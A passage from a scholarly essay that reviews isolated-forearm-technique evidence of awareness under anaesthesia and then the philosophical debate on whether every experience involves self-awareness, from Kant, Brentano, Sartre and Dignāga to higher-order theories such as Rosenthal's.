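*Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies with 1,131 patients, of whom 393, or 34.8 per cent, had responded at some point. That is more than seven times the rate Sanders and colleagues found, even though the pool includes their 260 patients. Without those patients, the rate is 381 of 871, or 44 per cent.

Much of the gap comes from the drugs. The 385 women having caesareans accounted for 202 of the 393 responders, and anaesthetists have traditionally kept doses low for such women to protect the baby. Many of the researchers also chose light doses on purpose, according to *Making brain monitoring routine*. Response rates for individual drug combinations ranged from none of 68 patients to all of 12. The 68 received an injected drug and breathed an anaesthetic gas from the start, whereas the 12 had only injected drugs, with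 a brain monitor to guide the dose. Two anaesthetists who did not know the results judged 16 of the 34 combinations to be light. Surprisingly, these did not produce significantly more responses than the others, but the studies differ in so many ways that they could easily hide an effect.

How often patients respond also depends on timing. A single injection of anaesthetic starts to wear off within minutes, while the anaesthetist waits for the relaxant to take effect, so the patient may be close to waking when the tube goes in. Lennertz and colleagues found that continuous anaesthesia before this point cut the odds of a response by more than half. The more recent studies counted responses only around intubation, whereas in several older ones researchers kept asking throughout the operation, which gave each patient more chances to respond.

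A painful stimulus can itself rouse a patient. Inserting a breathing tube and making the first incision are both strong stimuli, so a patient who squeezes when asked just after either one might not have responded a few minutes earlier. This makes it hard to compare studies that tested patients at different moments.

Finally, the studies selected different people. In the 2017 study, responders were 39 on average and the other patients 51. Among its patients under 40, 11 per cent responded, the same rate that Lennertz and colleagues found. In their study, 13 per cent of women and 6 per cent of men responded. Linassi and colleagues found fewer responses during surgery among older patients and those given a sedative beforehand.

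One in three is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for someone having an ordinary operation today. But even the lower rates are far above the one or two patients in a thousand who remember being awake. The technique can also miss patients who hear the command but are too weak to squeeze, and Sanders and colleagues regard their own figure as conservative.

### What a squeeze shows

Anaesthetists disagree about what state a responder is in. In a published debate with Russell and Michael Wang, Jaideep Pandit argues that responses range from nothing, through obeying a command, to moving the hand unprompted to attract attention, and that each kind reflects a different mental state. He thinks patients can be in a halfway condition, "dysanaesthesia", in which they keep some wakefulness, perhaps enough to remember events later, but are impaired enough for surgery to go ahead. Russell and Wang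 reply that responses don't fall into such neat types and that the technique prevents patients from showing more. They think the safest course is to treat any response as a sign of awareness.

Russell and Wang are right that a patient who can move only one hand, and is only asked to squeeze it, has little chance to show a clear mind. But their final point is about what an anaesthetist should do. If ignoring an awake patient could do serious harm, it makes sense to give more anaesthetic after any squeeze, even if most responders are only half awake. Pandit could accept that policy and still be right about the patients' mental states. A half-awake patient could still be in pain, since people can hurt while confused and drowsy.

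The hand might simply close automatically when someone holds it and speaks. Lennertz and colleagues tested this by giving patients a nonsense statement as well as a command. Thirteen patients responded only to the command, and four responded only to the nonsense. If the words made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. The meaning of the words probably mattered, but the evidence is not strong, and the four patients who responded only to the nonsense suggest that some squeezes are automatic.

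The squeezes that answer a question about pain are more informative. To answer, a patient has to understand the instruction, notice whether she is in pain, and give one signal if she is and another if she isn't. This is a report, and we would believe it from an awake patient. Half of the responders in the 2017 study also had signs of bodily stress, such as a racing heart, compared with 2.4 per cent of the others. These signs add only a little evidence of pain, because a body can react to a tube in the throat without the patient feeling anything. But the answers make it likely that some patients feel pain under anaesthesia and then forget it.

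### Obeying a command and pulling away from a cut

Movement in response to the knife is much weaker evidence of experience than movement in response to a command. *Making brain monitoring routine* attributes it largely to spinal reflexes. In a trial with 100 patients who had urological surgery without a muscle relaxant, someone told them every two minutes to move. Twenty-four moved during surgery, but none moved in response to the command. As the anaesthetic wore off, patients moved to expel the breathing device from their throats, yet they did not obey until they had woken. Such movements serve a purpose, as the headless frog's wiping does, but they occur without any sign that the patient can understand speech.

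These results are puzzling, because patients without a relaxant can squeeze with either hand and might be expected to respond at least as often. Pandit (2025), in *Absence of Movement to Command With a Pseudo-"Isolated Forearm Technique"*, again found no movement to command in patients who were not paralysed and were breathing for themselves. One likely reason is that when an unparalysed patient stirs by reflex, the anaesthetist sees it and gives more anaesthetic, perhaps well before the patient is awake enough to understand a command. Paralysis removes this warning. The urology patients also had no tube between their vocal cords, which is a strong stimulus.

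Hall was right to separate reflexes from the will, but he would have needed to ask Wombell a question during the amputation to learn much from it. Even that might have failed, because ordinary conversation tended to wake Wombell from his mesmeric sleep.

### Can brain recordings replace the squeeze?

If a recording of brain activity reliably showed consciousness, researchers would not need to rely on patients' hand movements. Many anaesthetists use monitors that turn the electrical activity at the front of the head into a single number. On one common scale, the bispectral index, the recommended range for surgery is 40 to 60. Linassi and colleagues describe an experiment in which awake volunteers received a muscle relaxant and no anaesthetic. Their readings fell into the surgical range, briefly as low as 44, though they were fully conscious.

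Raw EEG recordings have not provided a reliable test of consciousness under anaesthesia either. Many doctors took a mixture of slow delta waves and faster alpha waves at the front of the head as a sign that an anaesthetic had removed consciousness. In *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia*, Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017) decided beforehand that a single patient who responded while showing this pattern would refute that view. Six of their 90 patients responded, and three of those six showed the pattern. None of the indices they calculated reliably distinguished responders from the other patients.

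Brain scans may work better, but there is still little evidence. In *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia*, Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues (2024) anaesthetised 25 healthy volunteers with propofol, gave them a painful stimulus and asked them questions. In the ten who responded, activity in the thalamus was more closely linked to the default-mode network, and less closely linked to a network that helps control attention and action, than in those who did not. But the researchers varied the dose between volunteers, so the responders may simply have had less propofol in their brains.

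A patient who doesn't squeeze may also have experiences that have nothing to do with the operating theatre. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* treats consciousness, connectedness to the surroundings and visible responsiveness as separable. A dreaming patient is conscious but disconnected. *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, a review, found only seven studies of the brain activity that goes with such dreams. In one, researchers repeatedly woke sedated volunteers, asked what they had just experienced, and compared the answers with the last 20 seconds of recorded brain activity. This leaves volunteers less time to forget a dream, but the method still relies on what they can say once awake.

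The isolated forearm technique can also detect experience only in patients who can hear a question, understand it and notice their own state. A patient who felt pain but could no longer do these things would not squeeze, and the researchers would count that person as a non-responder.

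## Does every experience include awareness of oneself?

Researchers who use the isolated forearm technique would miss a patient who was in pain without noticing it. Many philosophers doubt such a patient could exist, because they think a pain would not be an experience if the person was in no way aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Harry Frankfurt, who asked in 1988 what it would be like to be conscious of something without being aware of that consciousness. He answered that this would be an unconscious experience, and concluded that "consciousness is self-consciousness".

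His argument shows at most that someone in pain is aware of the pain, not that she is also aware of herself as the one who has it. Philosophers have used "self-awareness" for both, so it helps to ask what each version of the claim requires the subject to be aware of.

### From Kant to Zahavi

In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), Immanuel Kant wrote that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations, such as perceptions and thoughts. A representation that it could not accompany would be impossible, or at least would be nothing to me. A woman listening to the rain need not think "I hear rain", but she must be able to, and she must be able to attach the same "I" to what she sees and remembers. Kant was mainly interested in knowledge. To judge that the roof is leaking, she has to put together a sound, a damp patch and a memory of a dry ceiling, which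 requires a single thinker who has all three. This demanding condition applies to representations that a subject can use in judgement, so it doesn't obviously rule out a pain in a creature that makes no judgements.

The Scottish philosopher James Frederick Ferrier thought that Kant had glimpsed an important truth and then lost it. Atwater, in *Ferrier's Demonstrative Idealism*, a hostile American review of 1857, quotes Ferrier's remark that in Kant's hands the principle "died in the act of being born". Ferrier's own version drops the words "be able to" and so requires actual self-awareness. The first proposition of his *Institutes of Metaphysic* (1854), quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Frederick Ferrier (1808—1864)*, is that an intelligence that knows anything must also "have some cognisance of itself". On this view, a woman who knows that Tuesday follows Monday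 also knows herself at the same time. Ferrier treated the proposition as self-evident and tried to deduce the rest of his philosophy from it, as Euclid had deduced geometry from axioms.

The proposition is about knowing, and Ferrier had earlier written that feeling is different. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Consciousness*, a series of articles from 1838–39, he used "consciousness" to mean the notion of self, and held that animals reason without it. He also wrote that in humans it accompanies sensations and emotions "by no means invariably". On that view, a man can have a toothache without any thought or sense of himself as the sufferer. The later book need not contradict this if having a toothache does not in itself involve knowing anything.

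In 1874, Franz Brentano extended the claim to every mental act, including simple ones such as hearing a note. He held that a single act of hearing is directed at both the note, its primary object, and itself, its secondary object. Hearing a note in this way requires no concept of "I" and no ability to reflect, so Brentano's condition is much easier to meet than Kant's. But he describes the listener only as aware of the hearing, and does not say whether she is aware of the hearer.

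Husserl and Sartre agreed with Brentano that an experience and the awareness of it are one act, but they denied that the experience is its own object. In their view, we live through an experience rather than observe it. Sartre went further in *The Transcendence of the Ego* (1936). He describes a man running after a tram who is conscious of the tram he has to catch, with no "I" appearing in his consciousness until he reflects. Scholars still disagree about what Sartre was objecting to in Kant and Husserl. Somers-Hall (2025) argues that he thought reflective and pre-reflective consciousness are organised differently, and that pre-reflective consciousness is a process. On any reading, Sartre held that all consciousness is aware of itself but usually contains no "I".

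Dan Zahavi, a contemporary phenomenologist, is more willing to speak of a self. He identifies the most basic kind of self with the first-person way in which a subject lives through experiences, so any awareness of one's experience counts as an awareness of one's self. But this follows from how he defines "self", and Sartre could accept everything Zahavi says about experience while refusing to call any of it a self.

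The distinction between awareness of experience and awareness of a self also appears in an Indian debate that began about thirteen centuries before Brentano. The Buddhist philosopher Dignāga held that every cognition is aware of itself, a doctrine called *svasaṃvedana* (reflexive awareness). He can't have meant that it is aware of a lasting self, because Buddhists deny that there is one. Candrakīrti, a later Buddhist of the Madhyamaka school, thought even Dignāga's modest claim was unproved.

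Most of these views share the principle that a mental state is conscious only if its subject is aware of it, as Kriegel points out in *Dignāga's Argument for the Awareness Principle*. He notes that analytic philosophers' arguments about this principle have mainly been against it, perhaps because its supporters find it too obvious to need an argument. Stoljar (2023), in *Is there a persuasive argument for an inner awareness theory of consciousness?*, collected the main arguments for it and found none persuasive. Three of these arguments have long histories.

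### The regress argument

Suppose a woman hears a note, and consider three claims about her:

1. Her hearing is conscious only if she is aware of it, and the same goes for any other state of hers.
2. Her awareness of the hearing is itself conscious.
3. That awareness is a separate state from the hearing.

Together, these claims require an infinite series of states. Her awareness of the hearing needs a further awareness to make it conscious, and that one needs another. Dignāga wrote that if one cognition is experienced through another "there is no end". He, Brentano and Sartre all avoid the series by denying the third claim, since no second state is needed if the hearing is aware of itself.

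The argument shows that the three claims cannot all be true of a finite mind, but it gives no reason to keep the first. First-order theorists reject that claim and so avoid the regress. Higher-order theorists reject the second, holding that an unconscious awareness of the hearing is enough to make it conscious. Phenomenologists reply that it is mysterious how two unconscious states could add up to a conscious one. That challenge is fair, but it does not apply to someone who rejects the first claim.

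Those who say that the hearing is aware of itself also disagree about how. Kriegel agrees with Brentano that it represents itself, because he finds the phenomenologists' alternative, an awareness with no object, too mysterious to accept except as a last resort. But he admits that a state is related to itself far more closely than a representation usually is to what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the reasonable question of whether the two views still differ much.

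The regress argument can establish at most that an experience, such as hearing a sound, includes awareness of that experience. Frankfurt compared consciousness to a source of light that makes itself visible along with whatever else it shines on. A lamp can do this without showing who is carrying it, and an experience could likewise include awareness of itself without including awareness of the subject who has it.

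### The argument from memory

You may remember the smell of smoke from the candles on your last birthday cake, and you may also remember smelling it. Dignāga argued that we remember only what we have experienced, and that this applies to our own past cognitions as much as to colours and smells. So if you remember smelling the smoke, you must have been aware of smelling it at the time, as well as of the smoke.

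Candrakīrti objected that this is circular because Dignāga wants to prove reflexive awareness from a kind of memory that is itself unproved. Silins, in *Speak, Memory*, thinks the objection fails because Dignāga needs to assume only that we sometimes remember our experiences. Almost everyone accepts that assumption, and it doesn't presuppose that the experiences were aware of themselves.

Another Buddhist, Śāntideva, explained the memory differently. In a verse given by the Tsadra Foundation, he compares remembering to "the poison of the water rat". As commentators tell the story, the rat bites a man in winter, and he feels the bite but not the poison. When the poison takes effect in spring, he realises that the rat must have poisoned him months earlier. In the same way, you may remember only the smoke and work out that you smelled it. The inference is so quick and reliable that it would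 feel like remembering.

*Recall the Memory Argument for Inner Awareness* (2025) makes a related objection. When people try to attend to their own experience, they often seem to find only what it presents. Someone who remembers how a car accident looked and sounded may therefore be remembering how the world appeared, not a separate awareness of seeing and hearing. Feelings seem to support Dignāga better, since nobody takes nervousness before an interview to be a property of the interview. But the nervousness could still appear to the candidate as something going on in her body, such as a tight stomach or a racing heart.

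Even if the argument works for remembered experiences, we forget most of our experiences. Kriegel tries to bring in the rest by arguing that every experience is one that its subject could in principle remember. Let *R* stand for "she later remembers the experience" and *A* for "she was aware of it when she had it". In logical notation, □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly". Dignāga's principle and Kriegel's addition then give

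$$\Box(R\rightarrow A),\quad \Diamond R\quad\text{therefore}\quad \Diamond A$$

This shows only that she could have been aware of the experience. To conclude that she actually was, Kriegel needs the stronger principle that if someone could remember a thing, they were aware of it (◇*R* → *A*). Silins shows that this principle is false of events in general. A friend sends Eric a singing telegram, but Eric rushes out with his earbuds at full volume and never hears it. He could have remembered it, since he could easily have heard it, but he was not aware of it.

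Kriegel could restrict the principle to experiences that people actually have, but Silins sees no reason to believe the restricted version either. If everyone laughs when tickled, it doesn't follow that everyone who could be tickled is laughing now.

If Dignāga is right that we remember only experiences we were aware of, then all the experiences we remember would have come with awareness, even if most others did not. A less ambitious defender would therefore have poor grounds for inferring that remembered experiences are probably typical of the rest. Silins compares this inference to concluding that all emeralds are observed because all observed emeralds are observed.

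He also sees a problem in George Sperling's 1960 experiment, in which people glimpse a grid of letters and can report only the row that a signal picks out. If they consciously saw the whole grid, they had an experience of letters that they could not remember, which is awkward for Kriegel. If they did not, they seem to have remembered a row they never consciously saw, which is awkward for Dignāga. Someone could reply that remembering the whole grid is at least logically possible, but such a thin sense of "possible" makes the stronger principle even less believable.

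Even if all these problems have solutions, the awareness would still be of the smelling rather than of a self. Evan Thompson's *Self-No-Self* (2012), however, uses Husserl's account of memory to defend Dignāga, and argues that this defence puts some pressure on Buddhist denials of the self. The idea has some appeal, since you remember the smelling as your own, and it is natural to suppose that you already experienced it as yours when it happened.

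But the mark may be unnecessary. Nobody can remember another person's experience from the inside, so any experience you recall this way was yours. If a diary has only one writer, she doesn't have to sign each page to show who wrote it. The memory system could likewise treat everything it retrieves as yours, whether or not the original experience included any sense of yourself.

### Sartre's immediate answer

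*Beetles and Nothingness* points out that the man counting cigarettes in Sartre's example need not stop and check before answering "I am counting" when someone asks what he is doing. Sartre infers that the man was already aware of counting, without thinking about it. He adds that the answer covers the preceding moments as well as the present one, so the question cannot have created the awareness.

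The inference is weaker than it looks, because people can give an immediate answer without having been conscious of it beforehand. Someone who is asked for the capital of France says "Paris" at once, though she was probably not aware of Paris a moment earlier. She could draw on her knowledge without being conscious of it, and perhaps the smoker could too. Stoljar's *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection* presents a theory of this kind, on which a rational person has a capacity to believe that she is in a conscious state when she is in one, much as she can avoid obvious contradictions. She uses the capacity when she needs to, and need not have been aware of the state all along.

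The smoker can also say what he was doing for the last half-minute without any awareness of his past counting. He has "seven" in his head and five cigarettes left to count, from which anyone could infer that he had been counting.

It also matters that Sartre's example is an action. Webb (2016), in *Savoir ce que je fais*, compares him with the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. The smoker knows he is counting partly because he set out to count. A person with a headache did not set out to have it, so if his knowledge of the headache is equally immediate, intention can't explain it. Sartre's example is therefore weaker evidence about sensations, the subject of the dispute over the severed cord, than about actions.

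The word "I" in the answer also doesn't show that the smoker was aware of himself. The question was about him, and he could hardly answer it in English or French without using the first person. If he had just said "counting", he would have conveyed as much. Sartre would agree, since he held that the "I" enters only with reflection.

### Is for-me-ness a feature of experience?

Zahavi and Kriegel call the common element in all experiences "for-me-ness". I can see that you are sad, but I don't live through your sadness as I live through mine. The taste of chocolate and the sight of a blue sky have little in common, but when I have them, both are there for me in a way that they are for nobody else. Zahavi and Kriegel think of for-me-ness as the manner in which I have every sensation, not as an extra sensation alongside the taste or the colour.

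Marie Guillot has argued that discussions of for-me-ness mix up three things, which she separates as follows:

| Term | What the subject is aware of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| For-me-ness | The experience | The ache is present to her |
| Me-ness | Herself | She is present to herself in having the ache |
| Mineness | The experience as belonging to her | The ache is present to her as her own |

The arguments from regress, memory and the immediate answer support at most the first row. The second and third rows need separate arguments, but philosophers have often assumed them without argument by switching terms. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry described all experiences as having a "quality of mineness" and as being tacitly given as mine. The current version instead describes a distinctive first-person presence, which is much closer to Guillot's first row.

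Robert Howell and Brad Thompson raise a harder objection. "For me" might mean only that I am the one who has the experience, in which case the claim is true but trivial, since every experience is had by whoever has it. Or it might describe a further feature that I can find in the experience, but they doubt that ordinary, unreflective experience has one. Someone absorbed in a film is aware of the film, and a sense that the film is there for her may appear only when someone asks her to look for it.

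Defenders can say that a feature present in every experience would be hard to notice, because we would have nothing to compare it with. That is true, but it leaves them with little evidence that the feature is there. They reply to another critic, Barry Dainton, that they never claimed the feature was something in addition to the experience. This answers the charge that they have invented an extra component, but it brings their view close to the trivial reading.

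I think Howell and Thompson's objection defeats the argument from for-me-ness to the self-consciousness requirement, though for-me-ness may still be an accurate description of experience. If for-me-ness is simply part of having an experience, a severed spinal cord that felt a pinch would have it too, so requiring it doesn't help determine whether the cord feels.

### Reports of experience without a self

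Some people say they have had experiences with no sense of self. If they are right, not every experience includes awareness of oneself, though every experience might still include awareness of that experience.

Psychedelic drugs such as LSD and psilocybin can produce what users call ego dissolution. In 2016 Matthew Nour and colleagues published an eight-item questionnaire to measure it. In an online survey, 691 people used it to rate 1,828 drug experiences, of which 1,043 involved psychedelics, 377 cocaine and 408 alcohol. People who had taken larger doses of psychedelics tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of 0.37), while the dose of alcohol made almost no difference, so psychedelics do seem to affect something specific. But a high score doesn't show that someone lost all sense of self, because some items are about feeling at one with the universe or being less absorbed in one's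 own concerns, and a person can forget her worries while remaining well aware of herself.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière relies more on detailed descriptions of the strongest episodes. Some users of the drug 5-MeO-DMT describe losing their thoughts and any sense of their body or of being somewhere, while some kind of experience continued. Millière distinguishes six things that philosophers mean by self-consciousness, from thinking about oneself to sensing one's own body, and argues that each is plausibly absent from at least one conscious state. Distinguishing them makes better use of the reports than asking whether "the self" disappeared, because people can lose one of the six and keep another.

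Meditators describe something similar without drugs. Thomas Metzinger calls it minimal phenomenal experience. In *The Functional and Embodied Nature of Pre-reflective Self-consciousness*, Gärtner (2023) quotes his description of a state with no location in time or space, no sense of agency and no minimal sense of selfhood. In early 2020, Alex Gamma and Metzinger ran an online survey in five languages, asking meditators to rate an experience of "pure awareness" on 92 items. They received 3,627 responses, 1,403 of them usable. They used a statistical analysis to sort the answers into 12 groups, and named one "emptiness and non-egoic self-awareness".

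That label closely fits the views of Sartre and Dignāga, because it describes an awareness that is aware of itself but contains no ego. If the meditators' descriptions are accurate, they count against the claim that every experience includes awareness of a self, but not against the claim that every experience is aware of itself. But about 44 per cent of the respondents practised Vipassana and 35 per cent Zen, and both traditions teach that there is no lasting self. These meditators may have found what they had learned to look for, or described an ordinary calm state in their teachers' words. The survey also sought out people who had had such experiences, so we can't use it to estimate how common they are.

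People with depersonalisation disorder feel detached from their own thoughts, feelings and bodies. They have usually not sought this experience, and most find it distressing. Mauricio Sierra and German Berrios tested a 29-item scale of such symptoms on 35 patients with the disorder, 22 with anxiety disorders and 20 with temporal lobe epilepsy. The scale distinguished the patients with depersonalisation disorder from the other two groups. One item describes feeling so detached from a pain that it seems to be somebody else's.

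Alexandre Billon takes such complaints almost literally and argues that these patients have lost a basic awareness of themselves that other people have. If he is right, and patients can lose mineness and still feel pain, then mineness is not part of every experience. But if they notice its absence, they must have had it before, so Howell and Thompson would be wrong to think that ordinary experience contains nothing of the kind. Alternatively, the patients might be missing the emotions and bodily feelings that normally accompany a pain, or something else besides mineness. Many report emotional numbness. They also tend to say that the pain is *as if* it were someone else's, and they still complain about it as people complain about their own pain.

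Thought insertion, a symptom of schizophrenia, is a more extreme case, because the patient believes that some of the thoughts in her mind are another person's. In a well-known case from 1970, a woman said that the television presenter Eamonn Andrews flashed his thoughts onto her mind as if it were a screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even she places the thoughts in her own stream of consciousness and denies only that she produced them. This seems right about her, since she calls it *her* mind. If so, she has for-me-ness but possibly lacks mineness, which again suggests that the first can occur without the second. Billon once proposed a different defence, that inserted thoughts are not experiences in the full sense, and that the patient is aware of them somewhat as one is aware of words on a page.

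### Whose experience was it?

A common reply to these reports is that somebody must have had the experience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "even the experience of freely-floating belongs to someone". The meditator was there throughout, and the experience belonged to her rather than to anyone else.

This is true, but it concerns who had the experience, not what the experience included. She also had a certain blood pressure throughout, and nobody infers that she was aware of it. Metzinger makes a similar distinction, which Gärtner endorses. We may be unable to imagine an experience without a self, but that could be because of how our brains work, and it doesn't show that every experience must have one. Gärtner still thinks that experience must have a first-person character, though he denies that this requires a self as such.

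A better version of the reply appeals to memory. The meditator says, "I had an experience with no self in it." If nothing in the experience presented it as hers, how can she now remember it as something she went through? Perhaps she was aware of herself after all, and has forgotten or misdescribed that awareness.

Millière and Albert Newen answer that her sense of herself may come from remembering the episode. She is aware of herself now, and she can recall the episode as part of her own past even if she had no such awareness then. We already know that memory can add a self in this way. Many people remember a childhood birthday from the outside and see themselves blowing out the candles, though they never had that view at the time. Silins calls these "drone memories" and uses them to argue against the idea that remembering replays a past experience.

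If memory can add a sense of self that an experience lacked, there is no contradiction in remembering a selfless experience. But memory can then presumably also drop a sense of self that was present, which weakens the evidence that selfless experiences have occurred. Someone could easily forget a faint sense of having a body, or of being the one who watches, in the hours before filling in a questionnaire. Researchers can't avoid this problem by asking during the episode, as anaesthetists do with the forearm technique, because a meditator who hears the question, understands that it is addressed to her and answers it has probably regained whatever sense of self she had lost.

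## Is a mental state conscious only if one represents oneself as being in it?

Higher-order theorists agree with Dignāga and Brentano that we are aware of all our experiences, but they think this awareness makes a mental state conscious. On the best-known version of the theory, this awareness is a separate thought about oneself, so a creature that cannot represent itself has no experiences.

Higher-order theories start from the claim that we are aware of being in every conscious state we have, which the American philosopher David Rosenthal calls the transitivity principle. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, treat the principle as common sense, because we would not call a pain conscious if the person was wholly unaware of having it. They use "aware of" to mean representing something, which can happen unconsciously, as when a word flashes by too fast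 for a person to notice but still affects what the person does next. This definition is meant to keep the principle from being circular, since "aware" and "conscious" often mean the same.

It is less clear that common sense supports the principle when "conscious" means "felt". Stoljar proposes that a state is an experience if, by its nature, being in it makes the subject feel a certain way, and his definition doesn't mention awareness of the state. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that unconscious anxiety can alter someone's mood, and so make them feel a certain way, without being an experience. Stoljar could answer that a mood is either felt, and so an experience, or only a tendency to behave anxiously, and so not a feeling. Common sense doesn't clearly favour either side.

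### A backache on a train

Suppose a woman on a long train journey is absorbed in a novel. Her back is sore and she keeps shifting in her seat, but she notices nothing until she finishes a chapter and realises that her back aches. Rosenthal's account of what happened would run as follows:

1. While she reads, she is in a state that registers trouble in her back and makes her shift her weight. Rosenthal counts this state as a pain, although it does not feel like anything to her.
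2. When she finishes the chapter, the pain causes a thought that she herself is in pain. The pain is now conscious.
3. She does not notice the thought, because she is attending to her back. The thought would become conscious only if she had a third-order thought about it, which happens when people deliberately examine their own minds.

The third step avoids the regress of awarenesses, but it doesn't solve the phenomenologists' puzzle of how an unconscious thought can turn an unfelt pain into an ache. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008) point to wine tasting, where two wines may taste the same to a beginner until she learns words for the difference. If new concepts can change what an experience is like, perhaps thoughts can give it a feel in the first place. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "oaky" describes the wine, not the taster's experience of it. The beginner may have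 learned to perceive more in the wine without having any thoughts about her own mind.

Lane and Liang list Rosenthal's conditions for a thought about one's own pain to make that pain conscious. The woman must actually have the thought, not merely be disposed to have it. She must affirm that she is in pain, not just wonder whether she is. And the thought must not seem to her to rest on inference. If another passenger remarks that she keeps wincing, she may conclude that her back must hurt and still feel no ache. Rosenthal does allow unconscious inference, because the thought would still seem immediate to her.

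The story illustrates the theory but does not support it. The woman may have felt the ache throughout without attending to it, as Lewes thought he felt the scratching of his pen. Or she may have had no pain of any kind until she stopped reading.

The first step also raises the question of what the thought is for, since the unfelt pain is already making her move. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* quotes Rosenthal's answer that the consciousness of mental states has no credible function and is probably a by-product of other processes. This is close to Huxley's comparison of consciousness to a steam-whistle, but Rosenthal thinks the pain itself affects behaviour and only its being conscious has little effect. If he is right, a headless frog might wipe off acid because of a pain it does not feel.

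### Where the self comes in

For Weisberg and Rosenthal, the thought that makes a mental state conscious has to be about oneself. They give its form as "I, myself, am in such-and-such a state", because being aware of someone else's pain, however directly, would not make that pain conscious.

She must also think of herself in the first person. Sebastián, in *Being Self-Involved Without Thinking About It*, recalls John Perry's story of a shopper who follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn bag. He stops only when he realises "I am the messy shopper". He had been thinking about himself, but not as himself. The woman might likewise see a wincing figure reflected in the carriage window and think "that passenger is in pain" without realising that the passenger is her. This thought would be about her, but on Rosenthal's theory it would not make her pain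 conscious.

Rosenthal thinks a minimal concept of self is enough for representing oneself as being in a mental state. The concept has to distinguish the person who has it from everything else, but that person needs no name, life story or belief in a lasting soul. He accepts David Hume's observation that we never find a self when we look inward, but replies that we can be aware of something by thinking about it as well as by perceiving it.

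This reply helps less with the meditators who describe experiences without a self. On Rosenthal's theory, the content of the higher-order thought determines what an experience is like. If that content always includes "I", it is hard to see how any experience could seem selfless. Rosenthal would have to say either that the "I" adds nothing to how the experience feels or that the meditators have described it wrongly.

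Sebastián argues that even Rosenthal's account of self-reference requires more than conscious beings can manage. He also thinks it rules out two people having experiences that feel exactly alike, presumably because my thought is about me and yours is about you, so their contents differ even when our headaches match. A defender could reply that the feel depends on how a thought refers to its subject, not on whom it refers to, but would then need to explain what this way of referring is.

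The rest of the thought may be at least as demanding as the "I", since thinking that one is in pain seems to require some concept of pain as a state one can be in. How simple that concept can be matters a great deal to whether infants and animals can have the thought.

### What the rival versions demand

Other theorists have tried to make the requirement easier to meet. For the woman on the train, their proposals compare as follows:

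| Theorist | What makes her backache conscious | Must she represent herself? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | She has a separate thought that she is in pain | Yes |
| Carruthers (formerly) | The pain is available to cause such a thought | She must be able to |
| Gennaro | Such a thought forms one complex state with the pain | Yes |
| Kriegel | One part of her state represents the rest of it | The state must represent itself |
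| Lau | A monitor classes the signal from her back as real, not noise | No |
| Fleming | Her brain infers that it is perceiving something | Not explicitly |

Peter Carruthers worried that Rosenthal's theory requires too many thoughts. Someone looking over a city from a tower seems to see hundreds of trees, cars and roofs at once. If each detail requires its own thought, or one enormous thought must cover them all, the brain has to do a vast amount of extra work for no obvious benefit. Carruthers proposed that a perception is conscious if it enters a short-term memory store from which it *could* cause a higher-order thought. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that we see less detail than we suppose. We see a grove of trees at the edge of vision as a group, and people are surprised to learn how little they can make out there.

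The two theories can differ about the train journey. If someone had asked the woman about her back while she was reading, she might have noticed the ache at once. On Rosenthal's theory, the pain was still unconscious before the question, whereas on Carruthers's it was already conscious if it had reached the memory store.

Rosenthal objects that being disposed to think about something does not make us aware of it. You could have attended to your left foot a minute ago, but that hardly shows you were feeling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a reply based on Daniel Dennett's remark that we know zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, even if we have never thought about it. But knowing this does not feel like anything until we think of it, so the example seems to favour Rosenthal. Carruthers also argued that a perception represents something more when it is available to a system for understanding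 minds, so that a perception of green also represents *seeming* green. He has since given up higher-order theories and now defends a first-order one.

Rocco Gennaro and Uriah Kriegel also think a mental state is conscious only if one is aware of it, but they treat that awareness as part of the state itself. Gennaro's book *Consciousness and Self-Consciousness* defends the claim that "consciousness entails self-consciousness". Kriegel thinks we always have a dim, inattentive awareness of our experience, much as we see things at the edge of vision. Gennaro replies that he finds no such awareness when he is busy putting together a bookcase.

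Rosenthal and Weisberg argue that the awareness of a conscious state cannot be part of that state. When someone consciously doubts that it will rain, she must affirm, in some sense, that she is doubting. A single state cannot be both a doubt and an affirmation, so there must be two states. This argument works only if we count mental states by their attitudes, which Kriegel need not accept. It is also hard to imagine an observation that would distinguish two closely linked states from one state with two parts.

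The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's theory requires much less. Cells in the visual parts of the brain can be active when nothing is in view, so the brain needs a way to tell real signals from noise. Lau proposes that a monitoring system does this and marks the good signals so that other systems can rely on them, and that a perception is conscious when it is marked in this way. The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming proposed in 2020 that the brain has a model of its own perception, and that the top level of this model estimates only whether there is anything to perceive, not what it is.

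Lau's monitor evaluates a signal and does not need to represent an "I". Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that this monitoring would make anyone aware of being in a state, and they note that Lau does not endorse the transitivity principle. So if Lau is right, consciousness requires the brain to check its own signals but does not require a subject to represent herself. Lau's account would then be a higher-order theory that does not require self-consciousness, at least in any ordinary sense.

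### Stones and livers

Alvin Goldman asked why thinking about a pain should make the pain conscious when thinking about a stone does not make the stone conscious. The simplest answer is that a stone is not a mental state and so cannot become a conscious one. Weisberg and Rosenthal add that the thought that makes a state conscious must ascribe that state to oneself, and a stone is not a state that anyone can be in.

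That answer does not cover states of the liver. A person who has read some physiology can think "I am metabolising bilirubin", and so ascribe to herself a state she is really in, without feeling anything. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that liver states cannot trigger the right sort of thought, which must arise spontaneously and without apparent inference.

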